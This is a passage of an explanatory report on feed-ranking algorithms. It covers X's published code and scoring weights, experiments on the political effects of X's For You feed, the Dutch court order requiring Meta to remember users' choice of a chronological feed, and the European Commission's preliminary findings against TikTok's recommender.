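Programmers use the word "weights" for both the scoring weights, the short list of numbers in the engagement formula, and the trained parameters, the far more numerous values inside Phoenix that turn a user's history into predictions. Since August 2026, X has published the scoring weights but kept the trained parameters secret.

| | 2023 | January and May 2026 | August 2026 |
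|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and filters | Large parts | Large parts | More complete |
| Scoring weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trained parameters of the live ranking model | No | No, though X announced a small sample model in May | No |
| Instructions that Grok gets for judging posts | Grok not yet in use | No | No |
| Users' data | No | No | No |

The part of the May release that assembles the feed would not compile because X had left out a shared module, to which Aras counted 18 references across 16 files. X's notes described a sample model of about 3 gigabytes and a script for running it, but the Phoenix folder that Aras downloaded contained only documentation. Before the August announcement, X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run the ranker themselves, according to Slashdot.

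According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August numbers give a like a value of 0.5, count a report 468 times as much in the opposite direction, and add 0.004 for each second that Phoenix predicts a user will spend on a post. A predicted 25 seconds therefore adds 0.1 to the post's score, as much as a 20 per cent chance of a like. A predicted one-in-10,000 chance of a report subtracts about 0.023, which cancels out a 4.7 per cent chance of a like.

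According to the blog post, the formula uses the predicted chance that a given viewer will report a post. It does not subtract a fixed amount for each report that other people have made, so one user's report does not erase 468 likes. A coordinated campaign of reports could still hurt a post through moderation or by changing what the model learns.

Outsiders can now see which behaviour X rewards and look for rules that favour some group of accounts, as the 2023 multipliers did. But a model can favour a group without such a rule. If users in the training data engaged more with posts from one political side, Phoenix could learn to predict more engagement for similar posts and rank them higher, although no line of code mentions politics. To detect this, a researcher needs the trained parameters or a large sample of the posts that people see.

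Bekavac and Mayer examined how much an auditor can learn from the code alone. Starting from the finished feed in the 2025 version, they traced each decision back to its source and found 13 points where the trace led outside the published files. The unpublished parts included the ranking model and the actual values of all 30 scoring weights, which the public files set to zero.

The 2025 code can attach a Grok label to each post giving its political inclination, with values including left, right and neutral. In a comment next to the label, a programmer wrote that it does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found that no filter or ranking step in the published code uses the label. But the software can also log how many left, right and neutral posts it served to each user, and the researchers could not establish whether X's unpublished services use those counts.

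They also warn that the 2025 release still contained files from 2023 that no working part of the feed used. These files referred to 36 settings that no longer existed, and a reader who did not check which code was still in use could easily have reported that X was running rules it had dropped. Nobody outside the company can confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

Researchers told Engadget much the same about the January version in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI doubted that a partial release would settle complaints about whose posts X favours, because Grok's role in the ranking remained unclear. The August update added the scoring weights, which addressed some of this criticism. But *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to that update, lists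 Phoenix's live parameters and Grok's instructions among the things X still withholds. It also lists several cutoffs for how severe a violation must be, which X replaced with a dummy value of 9.99.

X said it wanted people to be able to find out "whether a platform is limiting their reach", according to Social Media Today. Its new label-checking tool gives frequent posters notice that users of most platforms do not get. But a post can also reach few people because Phoenix predicts little engagement with it, and then there may be no label to show.

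### Seven weeks on the other feed

*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to For You or the chronological feed, and paid $2.50 to those who stayed on their assigned feed and returned for a second survey. The study was completed by 4,965 people, after an average of just over seven weeks.

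Before the study, 3,759 of these people had been using For You, the default, and 1,206 had chosen the chronological feed. Because the researchers assigned feeds at random within each group, they could measure the effect of switching the ranking on among chronological users and of switching it off among For You users, in each case by comparing people who switched with people who didn't. The 2020 trial of a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram had tested only switching the ranking off.

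| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to For You | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put Republican issues first | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Found the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 points | −0.8 |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 points | −1.6 |
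| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 points | +0.2 |

(The effects come from unrounded figures, so they can differ slightly from the gap between the columns.)

The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. The second row concerns the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the third concerns opinions of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. In the table, all of the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are.

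The estimates are rough because the first experiment included only 1,206 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.8 to 10.2 points for the Trump question and 1.8 to 13.0 for the Zelensky question, so the true effects could be much smaller or larger than the headline numbers. The researchers also asked many questions, which raises the odds that some answers will differ by chance. They therefore combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching to For You moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is a modest shift, though it happened in seven weeks. The result would be very unlikely to arise by chance (P = 0.004), and it is better evidence than any single row of the table.

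Neither switching the feed on nor switching it off had a significant effect on partisanship or affective polarization, and the estimate for switching it on was almost exactly zero. Life satisfaction did not change significantly either. It seems that people can come to view Zelensky less favorably or worry more about immigration without feeling any differently about Democrats and Republicans. Measuring only polarization would have missed the feed's political effects.

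People who switched For You off showed no significant shift back in a liberal direction within seven weeks. This null result is more informative than most because the experiment was three times as large as the switching-on experiment. The estimated change on the combined index was 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.045 either way, calculated from the published P value. The data therefore allow for a liberal shift of at most about 0.03 standard deviations, a quarter of the conservative shift that switching on produced.

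### What For You added and removed

Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in each feed, so the researchers could compare the two feeds for the same person at the same time. They used Meta's language model Llama 3 to sort the posts by political leaning and account type, and had people check the results.

| Share of posts | Chronological | For You |
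|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The largest change was in posts from news outlets, which were 58 per cent less common in For You than in the chronological feed. Both liberal and conservative outlets lost more than half of their share, while posts from activists and entertainers became more common. For You also favoured posts that were already popular, with an average of 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

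For You favoured conservative posts, but by less than the political results might suggest. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, in a sample that was 46 per cent Democrats and 21 per cent Republicans. Allowing for differences between users, For You increased the share of conservative posts by about 20 per cent and the share of liberal posts by about 3 per cent. Conservative posts rose from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent of the political posts Democrats saw, and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent of those Republicans and Independents saw. Yet opinions changed mainly among Republicans and Independents, and barely among Democrats. The sample is too small to be sure of that difference, but it would make sense if conservative posts mostly persuade people who already partly agree with them.

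The code that Twitter published in 2023 does not settle why the ranking favoured conservative posts. Musk endorsed Trump a year after the experiment, but his ownership can't be the whole explanation. Bekavac and Mayer cite Twitter's own research, from before he bought the company, which found that the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. The code included multipliers for paying accounts, which would have helped conservatives if they were more likely to pay, but neither study tested this. Conservative posts may also have drawn more engagement.

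### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues think that followed accounts explain why switching the ranking on had an effect and switching it off did not. For You shows people posts from accounts they don't follow, and some people then follow those accounts. If they later return to the chronological feed, they still see posts from those accounts.

The researchers tested this by checking which accounts 2,387 participants followed, with their permission. People who had switched to For You were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. People who had switched For You off still followed much the same kinds of accounts as people who had left it on.

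A further test examined people's chronological feeds at the end of the study, including those of people using For You. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to For You had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the study. The 60 per cent figure is uncertain because only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and most of them had probably started on For You.

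I expect this mechanism to work on any platform where users follow accounts that the ranking has introduced to them. It may explain why the 2020 Meta trials found so little, because most participants had probably been following such accounts for years. But no participant in the X experiment switched the ranking on and then off again. The researchers infer the lasting effect by comparing different people, who had chosen different feeds to begin with.

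### How far the result reaches

That choice is the most serious difficulty. People had to change the default to use the chronological feed in 2023, and those who had done so were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for serious news. Because participants were randomly assigned, these differences do not bias the estimated effect of switching the ranking on for people like them, but they make it harder to say that the other three-quarters of participants would have responded the same way when they first encountered the ranking.

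Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other in age, education and similar traits, and the pattern of results held. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. People who deliberately avoid a ranked feed might be influenced more or less by it than people who never thought about the setting.

Compliance is a smaller worry. About 85 per cent of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers could check this directly only for people with the browser extension, 89 per cent of whom were on the right feed. People who ignored their assignment would normally make the two groups more alike and shrink the measured effect, so poor compliance is unlikely to have created that effect. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often (22.7 per cent compared with 20.9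 per cent), but the researchers' checks suggest that this does not explain the results. Participants knew which feed they were using, but it is hard to see why that would turn them against Zelensky.

The most important limitation is that the experiment ran from July to September 2023, when X still used the hand-built ranking. X has since replaced the ranking model, changed the weights and dropped the multipliers for paying accounts. Phoenix may favour conservative posts more or less than the old system did, or not at all. The mix of people who post on X may have changed too. The study is good evidence that a ranked feed can shift political opinions, and it weakens the case that the Meta trials had settled the matter, but its results can't be used to estimate how For You affects its users in 2026.

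### Anger, preferences and a reordered feed

In the 2025 audit *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that the same engagement-based ranking picked for users with the tweets in those users' chronological feeds, and asked the users what they thought of both. The ranking amplified tweets that were emotional or hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking picked for them.

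The 2023 weights help explain this. A reply counted as much as 27 likes, but someone who writes a furious reply to a post may not want to see more posts like it. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences, which the same researchers explored, would correct for this but could show people fewer views they disagree with.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, concluding that the feed put engagement ahead of everything else. The feed also showed more ragebait (posts written to provoke anger) to self-described Democrats, according to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026). The reason is unclear, but Democrats on X may often argue with conservative posts, and the model may treat the arguments as interest. That would fit with the 2023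 finding that For You nearly doubled the conservative share of political posts shown to Democrats without changing their opinions.

Neither of these studies shows that angry posts change how people feel about the other party in the longer run. Piccardi and colleagues tested this more directly in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025). Their browser extension reordered people's For You feeds as the pages loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved those posts up for some people and down for others. The trial involved 1,256 people and lasted ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. The reordering changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

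The two trials changed different things, which may explain why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on affective polarization and Gauthier and colleagues found none after seven weeks. Switching between For You and the chronological feed changes the amount of news, entertainment, activism and popular material at once, and some of these changes may offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of one type of post. Their result suggests that a platform could reduce hostility somewhat by ranking such posts lower without changing the rest of its ranking. The ten-day trial was too short to show whether the effect would fade as people got used to the new feed.

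Researchers who want to test a different ranking normally need the platform to run it for them, as Meta did in 2020. The browser extension lets them test rankings without the platform's help, including ones the company has never considered and might not like.

### The European Commission's inquiry

X published its code voluntarily, but it also has legal duties over its ranking in the European Union. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

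In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under this law. Bekavac and Mayer explain that the fine covered three breaches: the misleading design of the paid checkmark, failures in the public archive of advertisements, and failures in researchers' access to data. It did not concern the ranking. The decision required X to draw up an action plan for the archive and researchers' access, so the action plan of July 2026 is part of that case and not a plan to change the feed.

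The Commission opened its case on X's ranking in December 2023 and extended it in January 2026 to cover X's move to a Grok-based ranking system. It also opened an investigation into Grok after X users got the chatbot to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images. On 3 December, Vergnolle (2026) still treated the outcome as an open question in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

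Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. She argues that they should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely related to it. She is mainly concerned with the images, but the omission also matters for the feed because X had built Grok's labels into its ranking code by September 2025. She also notes that the US administration is pressing the EU to enforce the law less strictly.

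The Commission can learn much more than a reader of the published code, because it can demand that X explain the design and logic of its ranking. Approved researchers can also request unpublished data, though it is unclear under the law whether this includes source code. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to run matched posts through the live model with the author's checkmark switched on and off, and to hand over the scores. The same test with similar liberal and conservative posts would help show whether Phoenix still favours one side.

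## Meta in the Netherlands: a court orders a lasting choice of feed

In autumn 2025, 24 days after the summons, an Amsterdam judge ordered Meta to change Facebook and Instagram under the Digital Services Act. The dispute was about whether users in the Netherlands could switch off Meta's ranking and have it stay off. The order left the ranking itself unchanged. The European Commission's case on X's ranking, under the same law, was still open at the time.

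### Three articles of the Digital Services Act

Article 27 requires online platforms that use recommender systems to set out the main parameters of those systems in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform that offers more than one way of ordering posts must let users choose and change their preferred one at any time, through a control that is "directly and easily accessible".

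Article 38 requires platforms that the Commission has designated as very large, including Facebook and Instagram, to offer users at least one option without profiling for each recommender system. A chronological feed meets this requirement. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal paper on online advertising, argues that users' right to such an option also extends to ads, since the Act's definition of a recommender system covers them. The Dutch case was only about posts, comments and reels (short videos).

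Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that seriously impair their ability to make free and informed choices. Designers call such interfaces dark patterns.

None of the three articles explicitly requires a platform to remember a user's choice after she closes the app. Much of the Dutch case depended on whether the articles imply that duty.

### How the apps hid the option and reset it

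Meta has offered a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram since March 2022. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, described its problems in the official extract of its summons, *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025). On Instagram for Android, users saw only the Instagram logo, with no sign of another feed behind it. On iPhones, a small "v" next to "For you" opened the menu. Facebook users had to go to a separate settings menu.

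The app went back to the profiled feed each time a user closed and reopened it, even if she had chosen the chronological feed. Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day therefore had to make the same choice ten times. She also had to return to the profiled feed to read her direct messages or see her activity overview. The comments under each post started in a profiled order, and she could change the order for that post only.

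Bits of Freedom (2025) attributed the design to advertising, saying that Meta earns most from a feed where it can show as many ads as possible based on users' interests and behaviour. The 2020 election experiments give this some support, since people with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram.

The Act requires very large platforms to pay for independent audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the resulting reports, quotes Meta's auditor, the accounting firm EY, as having found that Facebook's control "was directly and easily accessible from the online interface". The Amsterdam judge found that Facebook's home page failed the same test. According to the study, the audits don't capture how users experience the controls. An auditor who confirms that a menu exists and works can easily miss that the app later undoes the user's choice.

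### The order of 2 October and the extra time

In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and three other organisations complained about the design to Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that supervises Meta because its European headquarters are in Ireland. Then the Dutch government fell, and the country scheduled an election for 29 October. Bits of Freedom decided it could not wait for the regulator. On 8 September it began summary proceedings, a fast procedure in which a judge can order provisional measures before a full trial. It acted for all Dutch users of the two platforms, about 9.9 million people on Facebook and 8.2 million on Instagram.

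The judge ruled for Bits of Freedom on 2 October. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the main steps of the reasoning. The judge reasoned that choosing a non-profiled feed takes an active step, so a user who moves to another part of the app has not deliberately changed her mind. Making her choose again each time does not fit the wording of Article 27(3), and it also conflicts with Article 25 because it causes "choice fatigue". The Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, part of the Dutch economics ministry, summarised the result as a duty to keep the user's choice until she changes it herself. This seems the better reading of the law, because a right to select a preferred option is of little use if the selection lapses whenever the user reads a message.

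The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choice of feed last and to make the option easy to find. As Golunova explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (2025), Meta would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

Meta had argued that any measures should end after the election and also that the changes would take six to twelve months. An order on those terms would have expired before it took effect, and Fabbri concludes from this that the company did not intend to comply at all. This is weak evidence of intent, because lawyers often plead alternatives that don't fit together. Bits of Freedom had already pointed out in its summons that X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and Strava had lasting settings of this kind.

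Meta appealed and asked the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) to suspend the order until 31 January 2026, saying the changes affected the core of its systems and needed privacy checks, testing, and approval from Apple and Google. Bits of Freedom suggested a quicker temporary fix, but the judges thought it would save little time and carry greater risks. On 28 October they suspended the order until 31 December. The Dutch voted the next day, so the remedy came too late for the election that had made the case urgent, though the judges pointed out that the order also applied afterwards.

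According to Meta, the changes went live on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling. That was a little over half of Meta's shortest initial estimate. About 4 per cent of users were to keep the old version until mid-March while Meta dealt with bugs. Based on the user numbers in the summons, that would be roughly 400,000 people on Facebook and 330,000 on Instagram.

Outsiders found it hard to check whether Meta had complied. In *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026), Bits of Freedom describes months of repeated testing with help from users and technical experts. Meta introduced the changes in phases and often showed different groups different versions of the same screen. A tester who saw the old design could not tell whether it was part of a trial, a bug or a breach of the order. By late August 2026, Bits of Freedom thought Meta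 seemed to be following all the orders, but still disputed whether it had done so on time.

### What the appeal settled

One working day before the hearing on 26 January, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, as Bits of Freedom recounts in *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), published by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. Meta said it still disagreed with the finding and would contest it in full proceedings. The appeal judges therefore did not need to examine the breach, and their judgment of 10 March deals mostly with urgency and money.

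| Issue | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Whether Meta broke the Act | The first judge found that it did, in provisional proceedings; the appeal judges did not review this |
| A lasting choice of feed | The first judge ordered it, and the order stands |
| An option that is easy to find | The first judge ordered it for Instagram's Android home page, Facebook's home page and the reels sections of both |
| The small "v" on Instagram for iPhone | The appeal judges provisionally accepted it as a common sign for a menu |
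| Functions missing from the chronological feed | No ruling, because Bits of Freedom had not tied a claim to them |
| The relative importance of each ranking parameter, with reasons | The first judge refused to order Meta to publish this |
| A "Profiled" label and a pop-up about the choice | The first judge refused these too |
| Meta's US parent company | The first judge dismissed the claims against it, and the appeal judges declined to bring it into the case |

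Campaigners have overstated the appeal result. In EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), the four organisations behind the Irish complaint wrote that the appeal court confirmed Meta's "continuing unlawful conduct". In the English translation of its judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) said the claims aimed to stop "(alleged) ongoing unlawful conduct". The judges were explaining why such claims are urgent by nature, even with the election over. Meta says it is "confident" it complies, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026).

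The judges found the penalty too weak. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the €5 million cap after 50 days, and further delay would have cost it nothing. The judges raised the cap to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days, but refused the €100 million that Bits of Freedom wanted. The higher cap could matter because 4 per cent of users got the changes late. If that counts as a failure to comply, the penalty for the 74 days from 1 January to 15 March would be €7.4 million, provided that the higher cap covers that period.

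Bits of Freedom announced in May 2026 that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, and the appeal was still pending in late August. The Supreme Court checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reassess the facts. Fabbri thinks that a win for Bits of Freedom could set an important precedent on Articles 27 and 38 across the EU, and that a win for Meta could bring the old design back. The first prediction looks optimistic because Meta dropped its arguments about those articles before the appeal judgment, so the Supreme Court may have only urgency and procedure to consider. The full proceedings that Meta announced would be a better test of whether the Act requires a lasting choice.

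### Regulators or national courts

Meta has mainly argued in public that the issue is "a matter for the European Commission" and European regulators, and that rulings by national courts threaten the EU's single digital market. This argument has some merit, because Instagram has worked differently in the Netherlands from the rest of the EU since January 2026, although the same regulation applies everywhere. If courts in other countries interpret Article 27 differently, Meta could end up with several versions of the same menu.

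But courts can enforce the Act too. In Jahangir's *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (2025), Rejo Zenger of Bits of Freedom said that national courts, national regulators and the Commission have parallel powers, with no hierarchy between them. The Dutch government took the same view in a written answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2025). It cited Article 21 of the Act and Article 90, which opens the way to collective lawsuits, and added that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. That court can therefore resolve conflicting national readings. Meta also created the present difference itself, since nothing stopped it from giving everyone the Dutch version.

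The regulators have been slower. Coimisiún na Meán opened two formal investigations on 5 May 2026, more than a year after the complaint. According to its announcement, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), it will examine whether users can easily select and change their feed, and whether the design manipulates them away from the non-profiled one. Meta told the Irish Examiner that it disagreed with any suggestion that it had breached the Act. Carolan, in *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe* (2026), suggests a timeline of two to three years, judging by the Commission's first case against X. (The Commission's preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026 concern addictive design, a different question.)

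A regulator's eventual decision could force changes across the EU. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of turnover, which Carolan puts at up to $12 billion for each violation, while the Dutch penalty cannot exceed €10 million.

Private enforcement also depends on someone willing to pay for it. Zenger said Bits of Freedom had to raise substantial funds quickly and risked paying Meta's lawyers as well as its own. The group asked the appeal court for its full legal costs. The judges awarded it €4,697 for the suspension proceedings and Meta's appeal, and left each side to pay its own costs for the points Bits of Freedom had appealed.

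### A choice between whole feeds

Dutch users can now reject Meta's ranking as a whole and stay on a chronological feed. They cannot ask why a particular post came first or never appeared, and they have nobody to appeal to. US lenders, by contrast, must give reasons each time they refuse credit. Bits of Freedom had asked for the relative importance of each ranking parameter, but that would have explained the system in general, not any single result.

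The order also does little for people who post. A photographer whose pictures reach few of her followers can change her own feed but not theirs. A reader who switches away from the ranked feed still follows the accounts it led her to follow. This is probably why turning off the ranked feed in the X experiment did not undo its earlier effects.

Still, a choice of feed has an advantage over an appeal. A person who sees hundreds of posts a day will not contest each one, but she can change a setting once, if the app remembers it.

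### How many people switch

Neither Meta nor the Commission appears to have published how many Facebook and Instagram users choose the non-profiled feed. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on topics including how often users switch to such a feed, which suggests that it did not have good figures.

In the 2023 X experiment, about a quarter of the American participants had already chosen the chronological feed over the default, but the share among Dutch Instagram users could be very different.

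Opinion polls show more enthusiasm. In a 2024 YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, 61 per cent were in favour of platforms ceasing "using behavioural profiling by default" and 9 per cent were opposed, according to People vs Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender* (2024). The campaign group commissioned the poll. The question was also about the default setting, which the Dutch ruling left as the profiled feed. Many people who would like a different default will never open a menu to change it.

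Low use of the old option would have been weak evidence of what people want, because the apps kept cancelling the choice. The Dutch changes allow a fairer test. Meta could compare how many people use the chronological feed in the Netherlands before and after January 2026, then do the same for a country such as Belgium, where it kept the old design. A large rise in the Netherlands alone would mean that the old design had kept people from using the chronological feed. If use rose little or not at all, most users may prefer the ranked feed or may not know they have a choice, and Meta would have to survey them to find out which.

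## TikTok's For You feed: regulators and courts question the ranking itself

The Dutch order let users opt out of Meta's ranking but changed nothing for those who didn't. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission went further and announced a preliminary view that TikTok's ranking itself breaks the Digital Services Act. It wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos. In the United States, platforms argue that the constitution protects their ranking from this kind of interference. In August 2026 one American judge refused to block a Californian law against personalised feeds for minors, and another ordered Meta to pay $567 million for harm to young people but did not require it to change its ranking.

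### A duty to look for risks

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess at least once a year the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. They must consider how the design of their recommender systems affects each risk. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, such as testing and changing the recommender.

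These articles don't require a user to complain, or anyone to explain why a particular video reached a particular person. This suits feeds better than an appeal would, because a hundred videos can together cause harm even if nobody would object to any one of them.

Companies assess themselves first, which is a weakness, so the Digital Services Act also requires yearly independent audits. However, Meta's auditor had approved a feed menu that a Dutch judge later found inadequate. Approved researchers can request unpublished data to study systemic risks, and platforms must give researchers access to public data. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the public-data requirement.

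The Act's maximum fine of 6 per cent of annual turnover applies here too. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, does not publish its revenue, but it reportedly hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

### How viewing time can fill a feed

According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends. The Commission calls this a rabbit hole when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Watching counts as interaction, so a user can get more dieting videos without liking any.

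A crude model with invented numbers shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 5 per cent of a user's videos are about dieting, and she always watches these for twice as long as other videos. Each day, the app divides her feed in proportion to the time she spent on each subject the day before. If today's share of dieting videos is s, tomorrow's is

2s / (2s + (1 − s)) = 2s / (1 + s)

The ratio of dieting videos to other videos doubles every day.

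| Share of dieting videos (invented) | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 46% | 63% |
| She taps "not interested" on day 4, which halves the ratio once | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 30% | 46% |
| She resets the feed after day 4 | 5% | 10% | 17% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| The app allows at most one dieting video in five | 5% | 10% | 17% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
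| The app ignores viewing time | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

By day 6 most of her feed is about dieting, although she is no more interested in it than on day 1. Her corrections only delay the growth, because the app keeps learning from her viewing time. TikTok's real system uses many more signals, and a real user might get bored, and then the share of dieting videos would level off.

European Commission officials complained that refreshing TikTok's feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The Commission says this is because TikTok gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something.

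### What TikTok failed to assess

The Commission opened its case against TikTok in February 2024. Its investigators obtained internal documents and data, and worked with psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design to study about 20,000 videos. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, from trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". One official told reporters that the tests did not need "access to the exact algorithm". By contrast, auditors of X's published code could read many of its steps but could not tell which posts ended up on top.

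Officials are keeping the test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. This is reasonable, but outsiders cannot yet judge how often ordinary users fall into rabbit holes or how strong the evidence of harm is. The Commission listed possible harms including anxiety, lower self-esteem and the worsening of existing eating disorders, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026). Under Articles 34 and 35, the Commission has to show that TikTok assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, but does not have to prove that the feed made any particular person ill.

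Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the "Concentrated Content" section of TikTok's 2025 risk report. TikTok acknowledges there that recommendations can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when every video follows the rules. But it doesn't rate this risk separately. It rates concentrated content together with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, for adults and minors alike, as "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them.

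Isola found little in the report about what TikTok shows people after they watch a first video on a sensitive subject. The report does not show how often similar videos follow, whether they become more extreme, or whether the sequence keeps people on the app longer. Without that information, it is hard to see how TikTok could have arrived at a rating for rabbit holes.

TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", software that tries not to recommend a run of similar videos on subjects that could be harmful when watched repeatedly. It works like the one-in-five limit in the invented example, but TikTok does not disclose its limit. To support the lower "Medium" rating, TikTok cites its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals cannot show whether dispersion works. Isola also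 objects that TikTok reports how many people use its controls but not whether the controls change what they see.

*Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, of the account of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. He had watched more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks. Of these, 73 per cent had themes of sadness or personal struggles, and about 10 per cent broke TikTok's rules on normalising suicide or self-harm. TikTok had changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld the change from a control group of about 10 per cent of users that included him.

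One account cannot show that the feed caused a death, since someone in distress may seek out sad videos. But this boy's account suggests that removing rule-breaking videos would have left most of his feed in place. Because TikTok's test had a control group, the company could have compared how much harmful repetition people saw with and without the change. That comparison would be much stronger evidence for a risk rating than a count of removed videos. Two US senators accused the company of running the test to see whether protecting users would hurt its profits.

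### The proposed changes and TikTok's reply

The Commission says TikTok should rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would be the most drastic change. Users actively engage with only a little over 5 per cent of the videos they are shown, so TikTok would lose most of its evidence about the rest. The feed would probably become worse at predicting both what people enjoy and what harms them.

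Relying on users' explicit preferences would not fully solve the problem either. A person with an eating disorder may like dieting videos and ask for more of them, so TikTok would still need to limit repetition.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). A spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) said that the statements misrepresented the platform's architecture and that users have "direct and intuitive control over their content experience". TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and answer in writing.

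Preliminary findings set out the case a company has to answer. The Commission can impose a fine or require changes to the feed only if it confirms those findings in a final decision. A case can also end in a settlement. In December 2025, the Commission closed another part of its TikTok investigation, on advertising transparency, after the company made binding commitments, IT-Online reported.

### Addictive design at TikTok and Meta

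Earlier in 2026, the Commission had issued related preliminary findings about features that keep people on an app, whatever the videos are about. It described TikTok's case in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and Meta's in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

| Preliminary finding | What the company did not assess properly | Safeguards the Commission considers weak | Changes it suggests |
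|---|---|---|---|
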